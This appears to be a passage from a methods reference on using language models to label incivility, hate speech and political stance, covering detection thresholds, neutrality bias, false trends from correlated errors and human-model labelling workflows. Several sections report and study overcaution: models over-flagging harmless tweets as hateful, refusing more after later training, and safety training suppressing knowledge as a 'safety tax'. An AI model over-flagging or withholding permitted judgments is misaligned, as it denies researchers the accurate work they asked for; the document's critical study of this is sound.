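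These names describe a model's errors on one task and may not apply to the same model on another. Mistral and Qwen flagged far too many tweets as hate speech but close to the right number as offensive. Zephyr flagged exactly the right share of tweets as hate speech, but only because its misses and false alarms cancelled out.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can separate a model's ability to tell harmful tweets from harmless ones (d′) from the threshold at which it applies the harmful label (c):

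d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates harmful from harmless text better. A positive c means the model tends to choose the harmless label, and a negative c means it tends to choose the harmful one. For Zephyr on offensive language, z(0.271) is −0.61 and z(0.031) is −1.87, so d′ is 1.26 and c is 1.24.

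| Model | d′, hate speech | d′, offensive | c, hate speech | c, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 1.24 |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.95 | 0.24 |
| Qwen | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.80 | 0.14 |

By this calculation, which assumes bell-shaped scores with equal spread, the three models were about equally good at separating harmful from harmless tweets. They differed mainly in their thresholds for labeling a tweet harmful. Zephyr's threshold was about one unit higher than the other two models' on both tasks, so it applied harmful labels more sparingly, possibly because of its training.

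All three thresholds were also about one unit higher for offensive language than for hate speech. All the models share this shift, so differences in safety training can't explain it. A more likely reason is that the prompts named the labels without defining them, so the models may have applied them differently from the people who labelled the tweets.

Safety training may not explain every difference between the models. On irony, which carries little social stigma, macro F1 ranged from 0.624 for Mistral to 0.804 for Zephyr, about as wide a range as on abortion, the task with the lowest scores.

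Older models also over-flagged. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that Llama 2 and Mixtral often treated harmless sentences as hate speech when they mentioned sensitive groups or topics. One example was a news-like sentence about vandals targeting the home of Black women in Maryland. GPT-3.5 did not over-flag in that study, but it flagged far too many of the tweets that Lu and colleagues studied for offensive language.

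### Four prompts and no general remedy

Kotte's plain prompt asked only for a label. A safety prompt described the model as a responsible assistant committed to "safety, fairness, and avoiding harm". A function prompt described it as a "deterministic text-classification function" and asked it not to give opinions. A reasoning prompt let it reason briefly before answering. The table shows the percentage of tweets that received each label.

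| Label and model | Reference | Plain | Safety | Function | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: Zephyr | 43.0 | 43.0 | 40.4 | 36.6 | 47.0 |
| Hate speech: Mistral | 43.0 | 75.2 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 65.0 |
| Hate speech: Qwen | 43.0 | 70.6 | 68.6 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| Against abortion: Zephyr | 67.5 | 27.9 | 25.0 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| Against abortion: Mistral | 67.5 | 43.9 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 53.9 |
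| Against abortion: Qwen | 67.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 47.1 | 40.7 |

No prompt corrected the errors across models. Reasoning helped most in some cases. It cut Zephyr's miss rate for hate speech from 31.6% to 20.2% without an obvious rise in false alarms. On abortion, it brought Mistral closer to the reference labels but made Qwen's estimate worse. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since the tests used only 280 tweets for abortion and 500 for hate speech.

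The safety and function prompts moved the share in the same direction in five of the six rows. If the models were choosing labels to appear responsible, the prompts should have had opposite effects. The result suggests that the models reacted more to a change in wording than to the idea of safety. Safety training could still be a cause, because a sentence in a prompt may be too weak to reverse what a model learned in training.

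### Opposition to abortion labelled as no stance

In the abortion task, the models labelled each tweet's writer as against abortion, in favour of it, or neither ("none"). People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against. With the plain prompt, Mistral and Qwen gave that label to 43.9% and Zephyr to 27.9%. Kotte reports that the models used "none" too often instead.

Careless errors alone cannot explain why Zephyr labelled so few tweets "against". Such errors would also shrink the largest category, because it has the most labels to get wrong, but an annotator who picked labels at random would still call a third of the tweets "against", more than Zephyr did.

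Safety training could make a model avoid assigning a strong political position to someone, or the model could be reading too literally. A tweet saying "Every life is a gift" does not explicitly state a position on abortion, but a person who knows the debate would probably recognise one. A single topic on which most writers held the same view is not enough to distinguish these explanations. It is also unclear whether the models would understate support for abortion by as much in a collection where most writers supported it. Kotte suggests testing the benchmark's other topics, which include feminism and atheism.

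### Guardrails and posts about the war in Ukraine

Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, compared neutrality bias with the strength of models' guardrails. In earlier work, they had collected more than 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. GPT-3.5 labelled most of them neutral, but the researchers and subject experts reviewed the labels and changed many to pro-Russian.

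The newer study tested Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon with the same posts and prompt. Rogers had already ranked these models by how often they refused to complete questions that invited stereotypes, such as "why are older men". Llama refused most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. The models ranked in the same order for neutrality bias, but the differences were small.

A random ranking of the four models would match the guardrail ranking once in 24 times, or about 4%. Even if the match is not luck, another difference between the models, such as how well they handle Chinese, could produce it. The small differences in bias are harder to explain if guardrails are the main cause. Falcon refused far less than the others and often completed stereotypes offensively, yet it also labelled most of the posts neutral.

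The prompt may explain much of the bias. It defined neutral posts as those that give factual updates and describe battlefield events without assigning blame. For the other two stances, it gave examples of slang, such as calling Ukrainian soldiers "UkNazi" or Russian troops a "weak goose". A post that helps one side by selecting convenient facts, without insulting anyone, fits the definition of neutral better than it fits the description of either other stance.

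The examples in the paper show the problem. The experts had changed GPT-3.5's label from neutral to pro-Russian for all five of these narratives.

| Narrative | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia captures a Ukrainian who insulted a dead soldier's mother | Neutral | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia | Pro-Ukraine |
| A British man leaves his family for a Ukrainian refugee | Neutral | Pro-Ukraine | Neutral | Pro-Ukraine |
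| Sanctions don't work and harm ordinary people | Pro-Russia | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Most Russians trust Putin | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia |
| Hungary refuses to sanction Russian nuclear energy | Neutral | Pro-Russia | Neutral | Neutral |

The report about Hungary assigns no blame, so "neutral" is a reasonable label under the prompt's rules. The experts considered the report part of a wider pro-Russian narrative about Western sanctions. They were probably right about its role in the debate, but the models had no instructions to judge that.

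Some of the other errors look like misunderstandings. Llama summarised the first story as the capture of a Ukrainian woman who was the mother of a fallen Russian soldier. Falcon labelled the refugee story as pro-Ukrainian, although the experts thought it stigmatised refugees. The prompt also asked for an English summary of at most 20 words with each label, and translating and shortening a post can remove the tone that shows which side it takes.

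Rogers and Zhang describe the agreement between the four models as remarkable, and worry that researchers might take it as a reason to stop consulting experts. The overall shares of each stance were similar, but all four models gave the same label to only one of these five narratives. Another weakness is that the experts corrected labels GPT-3.5 had already assigned instead of labelling the posts independently, so what they looked for may have affected which labels they changed.

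Some separate evidence suggests that training makes models sound neutral. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a model trained to follow instructions wrote balanced answers to all 84 political prompts, although its internal activity still showed a partisan lean. The paper notes that a model can't give a balanced answer when it has to agree or disagree with a statement. In a labelling task, the "neutral" option may let a model avoid taking sides. However, labelling is closer to judging answers, where Radharapu and colleagues found models less neutral.

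### Testing whether safety training is the cause

Neither main study isolates the effect of safety training. Kotte acknowledges that the three models differ in their original training, data and later training. Zephyr is described as heavily preference-optimised, but this doesn't isolate safety training either, because preference training can reward helpfulness as well as harmlessness. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Mistral had very different hidden biases even before it applied preference training to them.

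Safety training does not necessarily make labels worse. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that heavily aligned models detected hate speech more accurately than minimally aligned ones (69.0% against 64.1%). An earlier version of the paper reported 78.7% for the heavily aligned models, which made the gap about 15 points rather than 5. The models also differed in ways other than alignment.

A cleaner test compares checkpoints (saved versions) of one model from before and after further training. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) did this with OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Refusals were 19 to 34 percentage points more common after the later training, depending on how the prompt described the situation. That training combined fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning, so the result does not show which of the three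 mattered. The test used only 20 items and did not measure the accuracy of incivility labels.

*The Alignment Veto* comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training because its 26 models include versions of the same model from successive stages of training, although it tested cultural knowledge. It concludes that safety training suppresses this knowledge, an effect it calls a "safety tax". The effect remained after the researchers relabelled replies that the judge had wrongly classified as refusals. Safety training might likewise keep a model from labelling incivility that it can recognise. But whether a comment is uncivil has no fixed answer, unlike a question about a festival or a dish, so a model can shift where it draws the line without losing any knowledge.

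Kotte warns that the error rates may not apply to larger models, whose safety training may be more or less intensive. Yue and Vance found over-flagging in Claude models, and Hakimi and colleagues found it in GPT-5.2. This looks more like overcorrection than leniency, but both studies compare finished models with human labels, so they can't show whether safety training caused the extra flags.

Researchers could test this directly by giving one model the same comments, codebook and prompt immediately before and after preference training. They would record refusals separately and measure d′ and c for the incivility labels. If only c changed, the training would have moved the model's threshold without affecting how well it separates civil from uncivil comments. To check whether harmlessness training was responsible, they would also need a version trained from the same starting point only on helpfulness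 preferences. To test for neutrality bias, they would need equal numbers of supporting and opposing posts on several topics to distinguish a general pull towards neutral from difficulty in recognising one side's arguments.

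## How labelling errors become false findings

Researchers usually report shares, differences between groups and trends rather than individual labels. The same labelling errors can leave one of these results intact and reverse another.

### Two errors that cancel

The simplest result is a prevalence, such as the share of tweets that are hateful. The share a model reports combines the hateful tweets it finds with the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

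measured share = (1 − miss rate) × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

With Kotte's figures for Zephyr on hate speech (a miss rate of 31.6%, a false-alarm rate of 23.9% and a true share of 43%), the measured share is

0.684 × 0.43 + 0.239 × 0.57 = 0.294 + 0.136 = 0.430

which is exactly right. Of the 500 tweets, Zephyr missed about 68 hateful ones and wrongly flagged about 68 harmless ones. A researcher who checked only the overall share would have concluded that Zephyr was an excellent annotator.

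The two errors cancel only when about 43% of tweets are hateful. With the same error rates, other collections would give these results:

| True share | Measured share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 26% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 43% | 43% |
| 70% | 55% |

When incivility is rare, as in the news comments that Yue and Vance studied, false alarms make up most of what a model labels uncivil. In a sample where crowd annotators rated 7.5% of comments toxic, Claude Haiku found 65% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the rest. It therefore labelled about 22% of the sample toxic, 4.9% correctly and 17.4% wrongly, so more than three quarters of the comments it flagged were false alarms.

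### Differences and trends

Errors that distort a share can do less harm to a comparison between shares. In the table above, two forums with true shares of 20% and 70% differ by 50 percentage points, but Zephyr's labels would show a difference of 22. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate, which is 0.445 for Zephyr. Its direction stays correct as long as the model flags a larger proportion of hateful tweets than of harmless ones.

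This holds only if the error rates are the same on both forums. Yue and Vance prove a formula for the general case. It applies to any result that is a weighted sum of labels, such as the slope of a line fitted to toxicity at different reply depths:

measured trend = (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate) × true trend + F + T

F = sum over harmless comments of weight × (flag − false-alarm rate)

T = sum over toxic comments of weight × (flag − recall)

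A flag is 1 if the model labels the comment toxic and 0 if it doesn't. The weight is how much the comment affects the slope, and it is positive for comments deeper than average and negative for shallower ones. F is therefore positive when the model's false alarms are more common deep in a thread, and T is positive when the model detects a larger share of the toxic comments there. If errors are unrelated to depth, F and T are zero on average, and the errors shrink the trend but cannot create or reverse one.

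Yue and Vance give an example with the same number of comments at every depth from 0 to 6, 10% of them toxic at each depth. A model finds 80% of the toxic comments. It wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at depth 0 and one percentage point more at each further level.

| Reply depth | Toxic comments found | Harmless comments flagged | Measured toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 × 10% = 8.0% | 0.05 × 90% = 4.5% | 12.5% |
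| 3 | 0.80 × 10% = 8.0% | 0.08 × 90% = 7.2% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 0.80 × 10% = 8.0% | 0.11 × 90% = 9.9% | 17.9% |

Measured toxicity rises by 0.9 points per level although true toxicity is constant. T is also zero here, so the whole rise comes from F. A researcher would report that toxicity is more than 40% higher six replies down than at the start of a thread. The model's kappa with the true labels is 0.58, higher than many published values for incivility.

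### A false rise with reply depth

In the real news comments, toxicity falls slightly with reply depth according to the crowd's labels, by 0.12 percentage points per level, but rises by 0.93 points per level according to Haiku's. Over five levels, that is a fall of 0.6 points against a rise of 4.7, in a collection where only 7.6% of comments are toxic. Unlike the crowd's labels, Haiku's would support the popular belief that online arguments get nastier as they go on.

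The two slopes differ by 1.05 points. According to the formula, about 6% of this difference comes from the shrinking of the crowd's small downward trend, and 90% comes from F. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku's false-alarm rate rose by 1.02 points per level, compared with 0.01 for a single human rater. Yue and Vance use this as a placebo test. Harmless comments should show no trend in toxicity, so a trend among them points to a problem with the labels.

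Most of the problem comes from the word "you". A form of it appears in 23% of harmless opening comments and 61% of harmless comments six or more replies down. Haiku's false-alarm rate is 16.9 percentage points higher for comments with "you" than for those without it, so this 38-point increase would add 6.4 points of false alarms over roughly six levels (0.38 × 16.9). That is about one point per level, close to what Yue and Vance observed. When they rewrote "you" in the third person, Haiku's distortion fell by two thirds and Sonnet's by 73%.

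Deep replies could still be ruder in ways that a majority vote hides. About 19% of the harmless comments had received at least one vote for containing an insult, but this share did not rise with depth. Votes for attacks on someone's identity did rise, by 0.12 points per level, and rejections by the commenting platform rose by 0.25 points. Deep threads may therefore contain slightly more hostility of some kinds, but these increases are at most a quarter of the rise in Haiku's false alarms.

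Labelling errors also affect comparisons by thread length and between news sites. With each doubling of thread length, the share of toxic comments rises by 0.15 percentage points in the crowd's labels and by 1.93 in Haiku's. Yue and Vance also compared pairs of news sites. In 74 pairs, the crowd's labels clearly showed one site to be more toxic than the other, and Haiku's labels reversed the order in 16 of them.

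Labelling errors can also hide real patterns. On Gab, a social network, hate speech falls by 1.95 points per level of reply according to human labels, but by only 1.01 according to Haiku's. Human labels can also hide patterns. In the news comments, with ratings from all of each comment's raters, toxic replies were 2.39 times as common after toxic comments as after civil ones. With one randomly chosen rater per comment, the ratio fell to 1.63, so a study with one annotator per comment may understate how far incivility spreads.

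A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. Yue and Vance repeatedly drew samples of news comments and tested each one for a significant rise or fall with depth. The table shows how often the conclusion differed from the one based on the crowd's labels for the same sample.

| Comments in sample | Haiku: different conclusion | Haiku: opposite conclusion | Single rater: different conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
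| 10,000 | 70% | 7% | 18% |
| 20,000 | 93% | 11% | 15% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 35% | 29% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 48% | 37% |

More comments reduce random error but leave the bias unchanged, so the false rise becomes more statistically significant. In most cases where the conclusions differ, the LLM labels show a rise and the crowd's labels show no significant trend. Single raters' labels also led to different conclusions from the crowd's fairly often, but never to the opposite one.

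### What a high kappa leaves open

Researchers usually defend model labels by reporting their agreement with human labels, but a kappa pooled across all depths doesn't show whether errors vary with depth. In the example with constant toxicity, the model's false-alarm rate rises with depth and averages 8%, and kappa is 0.58. Kappa would be the same if the rate were 8% at every depth, and the labels would correctly show no trend. It would also be the same if the rate fell from 11% to 5%, but the labels would then show a false decline.

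Few human teams reach a kappa of 0.9 when labelling incivility, and even that level of agreement allows a wide range of results. If an annotator has this kappa with the crowd's labels and flags the same number of comments as the crowd, it misses about 8,800 of the roughly 95,000 toxic comments and wrongly flags as many harmless ones. If these errors are unrelated to depth, the slope barely changes, from −0.12 to about −0.11 points per level. If the missed comments all open threads and the wrongly flagged ones are all among the deepest replies, the slope becomes +1.65. Swapping the positions of the two kinds of error gives −1.30. Yue and Vance prove that any slope between these extremes is also possible, and that at a kappa of 0.5 the range is −3.02 to +7.12.

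Real annotators are unlikely to make errors arranged so perfectly. In six of the seven sets of comments that Yue and Vance analysed, annotators with a higher kappa tended to distort the depth trend less, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 significantly reversed any measured pattern. A low kappa is therefore a useful warning, and every language model they tested on the news comments had a low kappa (0.10 to 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a single rater).

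However, kappa was a poor guide to choosing between those models. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 and flagged as many as the crowd did, its kappa was 0.31, and in its labels toxicity rose by 0.23 points per level of depth. Google's Gemma had a lower kappa of 0.26, but its slope was −0.22, much closer to the crowd's −0.16 on the same sample. Choosing a prompt by kappa would also have increased the error, because adding eight labelled examples raised Haiku's kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but made the false rise steeper by 0.29 points per level.

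### Incivility among parliamentarians

*Elite Political Discourse has Become More Toxic in Western Countries* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2025) used Perspective to score almost 18 million tweets by parliamentarians from 17 countries, and reported that toxicity had nearly doubled over five years. A revised version used GPT-4.1 to label 13.8 million tweets from 26 countries, sent between May 2017 and March 2022. Severe incivility rose from about 2.7% of tweets in 2017 to 5.8% in 2021–22.

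GPT-4.1 scored each tweet from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil), and a score of 2 or more counted as severe. The prompt classifies "The policy failed" as civil, but "The minister is incompetent" and accusations of lying or corruption as severe. "Severe incivility" therefore includes accusations that are a normal part of opposition politics and may sometimes be true.

In a check described in the paper's supplement, four trained coders labelled 1,195 tweets without seeing the model's scores. The sample deliberately included many tweets near the boundary between mild and severe. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large differences in score more than small ones, was 0.74 between GPT-4.1 and the coders, or 0.80 after weighting the sample to resemble the full collection. It was 0.77 between the two main coders. For severe incivility, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.84 and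 a recall of 0.65, so it missed about a third of the tweets that the coders considered severe.

The precision and recall figures may not apply to the full collection. Together with the published disagreement rates, they imply that GPT-4.1 flagged about 280 of the 1,195 tweets, but the sampling plan called for 600 tweets with severe scores. The researchers may have drawn the sample using an earlier set of scores.

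This check would catch a model that misunderstood the scale or flagged far too many tweets. But as the news comments show, a model can pass and still produce a false trend. That could happen here if its error rates changed between 2017 and 2022. Törnberg and Chueri argue that errors unrelated to party, country or time would make their estimates too small, which follows from the formula above. They compared errors across languages, countries and parties but report no comparison across years, and they acknowledge that they can't prove the errors are unrelated to these factors.

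Changing error rates probably do not explain the whole rise. If the precision of 0.84 is roughly right for the full collection, false alarms make up only about 0.8% of all tweets, far less than the 3.1-point rise. Missed tweets could explain the rise only if the share of severe tweets that GPT-4.1 caught more than doubled between 2017 and 2021–22. A smaller change in either error rate could still exaggerate the trend. The coded tweets are public, so other researchers could calculate the error rates for each year, although a few hundred tweets per year would give only rough estimates.

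Comparing GPT-4.1's labels with the coders' would not reveal every problem. Twitter doubled the maximum length of most tweets in November 2017, six months into the period. A longer tweet has more room for an attack, and the prompt bases the score on the worst phrase in the tweet. The coders and GPT-4.1 could therefore agree on every label and still record a rise in scores that came partly from longer tweets.

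Törnberg and Chueri also repeated the analysis with other measures. The table shows the factor by which the odds of incivility changed per standard deviation of time, which is roughly a year and a half. For Perspective, the factor applies to the average toxicity score, on the same scale.

| Measure | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, severe incivility | 1.15 | 1.08 to 1.21 |
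| GPT-4.1, any incivility | 1.06 | 1.01 to 1.10 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, severe incivility | 1.09 | 1.04 to 1.15 |
| Perspective, average toxicity | 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.03 |

The rise also appeared in the labels from XLM-RoBERTa, an open model, although it labelled 8.0% of tweets as severe, compared with GPT-4.1's 5.1%. But the researchers had trained XLM-RoBERTa first on GPT-4.1's labels for a tenth of the collection, and then on 1,695 human-coded tweets. If GPT-4.1 handled the language of 2021 differently from that of 2017, XLM-RoBERTa probably learned to do the same. Other researchers can rerun XLM-RoBERTa to reproduce the rise without access to GPT-4.1, but its agreement with GPT-4.1 is weak evidence against a bias in GPT-4.1's labels.

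Perspective is the only independent measure in the table, and it shows no rise. Törnberg and Chueri attribute the lack of a rise to Jigsaw's unannounced retraining of Perspective and its poor coverage of some languages. Both problems are real, but retraining can distort a trend only if different versions of the model scored tweets from different years. If Perspective's scores are unsuitable for measuring trends, they don't support the rise reported in the 2025 version either. The evidence for a rise now comes mainly from GPT-4.1.

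The differences between parties are better supported, because scores from Perspective and GPT-4.1 both show more incivility among populist parties and less among parties in government. Törnberg and Chueri add that GPT-4.1 missed severe tweets from the radical right more often than it wrongly flagged tweets as severe, so the true gap between the radical right and other parties should be larger than the measured one. Their figures do not support this for every comparison. In the coded sample, GPT-4.1 undercounted severe tweets by about 7 percentage points for both the radical right and social democrats, and by about 10 points for liberals. These errors would leave the gap between the radical right and social democrats unchanged and slightly exaggerate the gap between the radical right and liberals, although the sample for each group is small (141 to 305 tweets).

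### How often the choice of model changes a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion, by accident or on purpose, because of the choice of model, prompt or settings. They collected 37 labelling tasks, including politeness and hate speech, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task.

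The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether posts containing a certain keyword receive a label more often than other posts. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. The first column below covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the other two cover hypotheses where they showed one.

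| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% |

With equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a real difference, GPT-4o's labels led to a wrong conclusion 31% of the time and the smallest Llama's 50%. Random labels produced far fewer false differences than GPT-4o's, as the formula predicts, because errors unrelated to the groups being compared only hide differences. GPT-4o's errors must therefore often have been related to the groups.

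These rates probably overstate the harm done by models. A real difference can fall just short of significance in the human labels, and changing a few labels is then enough to make it significant. Error rates were highest near the usual threshold of p = 0.05, where they approached 70%. A second set of human labels would change some of these conclusions too, as the single raters did in Yue and Vance's samples. However, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier for the models.

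A language model's labelling accuracy, measured by F1, explained little of the variation in false findings. The researchers' statistical model accounted for only 15% of that variation, and F1 made up 7.7% of this share. Prompt style, such as whether the prompt included examples, explained almost none of the variation. Tasks on which people agreed closely were no less prone to false findings than others.

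A researcher who wants a particular result can usually find a model and prompt that produce it. At least one combination of model and prompt gave a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and at least one reversed the direction of 68% of the real differences. The 94% is less surprising given that each hypothesis was tested with about 90 or more combinations. Even 35 independent tests of a nonexistent difference would give at least one significant result 83% of the time. Chance is much less likely to reverse a real difference, so the 68% is stronger evidence that the models' errors are systematic.

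The choice of prompt can change a finding even when no statistical test is involved. In Kotte's abortion task, opponents of abortion were a minority (37%) in Mistral's labels under one prompt and a majority (54%) when only the prompt changed. Researchers make many other choices that readers seldom notice. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) compares 11 set-ups that differ in wording, examples, randomness settings and whether the model labels texts singly or in batches.

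Current models may lead to fewer wrong conclusions than the ones Baumann and colleagues tested. The newest of those were GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and larger models did better within each family. But *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds that even frontier models disagree with one another, and argues that because their errors differ, the estimated relationship between two variables can depend on which model labelled the data.

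## Dividing the labelling between people and models

Researchers can divide the labelling of comments between people and a model. Ways of doing this differ in which comments people see and whether they see the model's label before choosing their own.

| Arrangement | What people see | Who gives the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Every comment, with the model's label beside it | The person |
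| Double labelling | Every comment without the model's label, then the comments on which the two differ | A person, where the two differ |
| Routing | Only the comments the model is unsure about | The model for confident cases, people for the rest |
| Voting | A random sample | The majority of several models |

Suppose a model labels the sneering comment "The buses need that street, genius" as civil. In a review, a person sees the comment with that label and accepts or changes it. In double labelling, a person labels the comment uncivil without seeing the model's label, and someone then settles the difference. With routing, a person sees the comment only if the model's confidence was low. With voting, the comment stays civil if most of the models label it that way, unless it is in the random sample that people check.

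### A coder in conversation with a model

Park and colleagues built CHAIRA, a web tool in which a coder and GPT-3.5 Turbo label the same comments, and the coder discusses with the model those they labelled differently. Of their 457 comments, they used 20 to train the model through its prompt, 50 to compare the four prompts, and 387 for a final test. Each prompt in the table adds to the one above it.

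| Prompt | Agreement with the human label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 66% | 0.26 |
| With definition and categories | 72% | 0.48 |
| With examples | 78% | 0.54 |
| With a logged conversation | 86% | 0.71 |
| Two people, in the earlier study | 88% | 0.76 |

For the last prompt, the coder chose a training comment that the model had wrongly labelled civil and asked the model whether a phrase in it might be implicitly uncivil. The model changed its answer, and the coder added the conversation to the prompt with a reminder to consider implicit incivility. This prompt also told the model to work step by step, so the conversation may have caused only part of the improvement.

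The model's agreement was measured on 50 comments and the two people's on 45, so each kappa has a standard error of about 0.1. The model's agreement could equal that of a second person or be clearly lower. The tool also let the coder look at the results on the 50 comments and then edit the prompt, so they were not a fresh test. The published agreement figures come from these 50, not from the 387 set aside.

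According to the paper's methods section, the reference labels came from the earlier study, where one researcher had assigned most of them, and the model had no part in them. The abstract can be read as saying that the labels rest on agreement between human and AI coders, which would make the test circular because the model would have helped produce the labels it was tested against. The test's actual weakness is that the tool displayed the earlier human label during the conversations, so the coder already knew which answer to steer the model towards. A high kappa partly shows that the model can learn one researcher's standard.

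The model and the human coder each missed things the other caught. The model missed implied insults until they were pointed out in the conversation. It also once labelled "What is your solution?" uncivil because it treated the examples in the prompt as part of the comment. The human coder labelled a remark about "Nancy's wall on Capitol Hill" civil, without realising that it mocked the politician Nancy Pelosi. The model identified the reference to her, but its explanation that the comment was hostile to immigrants looks doubtful, since a wall meant to keep people in on Capitol Hill more likely refers to politicians.

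Park and colleagues count it as a strength that the model's explanations changed the coder's mind several times. The background information was useful for the Pelosi comment, but bad explanations can also persuade a coder.

### Drift towards the model's label

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how far people follow a model's suggestions when several answers are defensible. Crowd workers chose among 20 themes for 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, with five workers per excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggested themes as plain text, as text labelled as coming from AI, or already highlighted.

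| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers also gave | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's F1 against the workers' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 of 0.79 is for the plain-text suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so F1 rose only because the human labels changed. The drift also changed the ranking of three personal motives for vaccination. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest, with 4 occurrences, when workers labelled without help, but it tied for second place, with 19, when they had suggestions.

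Some of the drift may be an improvement. A worker considering 20 themes can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion serves as a reminder. That explanation is less plausible when the only choice is between civil and uncivil. However, a coder trained with a codebook may resist suggestions better than these workers did.

Drift towards the model's labels can hide its errors. In the invented example from the start of this reference, a model finds 80 of 100 uncivil comments and wrongly flags 90 of 900 civil ones. Suppose reviewers who see the model's labels correct only half of its mistakes. The reviewed labels then count 135 comments as uncivil: the 80 the model found, 10 it had missed and 45 false alarms the reviewers didn't correct. Measured against these labels, the model's precision is 125 / 170, or 74%, instead of 47%, and its F1 is 0.82 instead of 0.59. The researcher would overestimate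 both the amount of incivility and the quality of the model.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check supposedly AI-generated figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. People caught 82% of spelling mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the rules to spot. Most wrong incivility labels are of this last kind, because a reviewer has to apply the definition to notice them. Because everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, it can't show how many errors people would have made without them.

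Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer suggested figures when they had to type in a correction for each one they rejected. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, so accuracy barely changed. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. A project that asks coders to justify their label only when they overrule the model would create the same incentive to agree.

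Two studies look more reassuring. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators accepted around 70% of a model's suggestions, and that rate did not rise as they went on. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, annotators of hate speech agreed with one another about as much with a model's hints (kappa 0.59) as without them (0.57). Neither result rules out drift towards the model's labels. A steady acceptance rate does not show what people would have chosen on their own, and annotators who all move towards the model can still agree with one another as much as before.

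Labelling without seeing the model's answer avoids the problem and may add little work. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, suggestions slowed coders down, though probably in part because coders also had to answer a question about the quality of each suggestion. When a person and a model label the same comments separately, the extra work is a second look at those on which they differ, 110 out of 1,000 in the invented example. Coders who label this way lose the model's background knowledge, such as who "Nancy" is. To keep both the independent label and this knowledge, a coder can record a label first, then read the model's explanation and record a second label if it changes their mind.

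### Sending uncertain comments to people

Routing saves much more work because people never see most of the comments, but it relies on a signal of where the model is likely to be wrong. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, tried two such signals with GPT-3.5 Turbo. One was the model's own statement of its confidence. The other was how much its answers varied when the same question came in seven forms, such as true or false, multiple choice, or a leading question. They measured this variation as entropy:

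entropy = − Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the seven answers with a given label, and the sum is over all labels. If all seven answers are "uncivil", the entropy is 0. A split of six to one gives 0.41 and a split of four to three gives 0.68, so a comment with the four-to-three split would go to a person first.

Variation in the model's answers was usually a better guide to which texts were hard than its stated confidence. On one collection of news items, GPT-3.5 stated a confidence of at least 0.8 for 94% of the texts, so its confidence did little to separate easy texts from hard ones. To measure the quality of the combined labels, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on them. The table shows its macro F1 for three of their six tasks.

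| Share labelled by GPT-3.5 | News topics | Stance on abortion | Conversations that derail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.602 | 0.713 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 0.879 | 0.539 | 0.631 |
| 20%, lowest entropy | 0.884 | 0.582 | 0.665 |
| 40%, lowest entropy | 0.882 | 0.551 | 0.642 |
| All | 0.826 | 0.536 | 0.541 |

The model could label 40% of the news items without lowering the quality of the labels. For stance and derailing conversations, the two tasks closest to disagreement and incivility, quality fell even when the model labelled only the 20% of texts on which its answers varied least.

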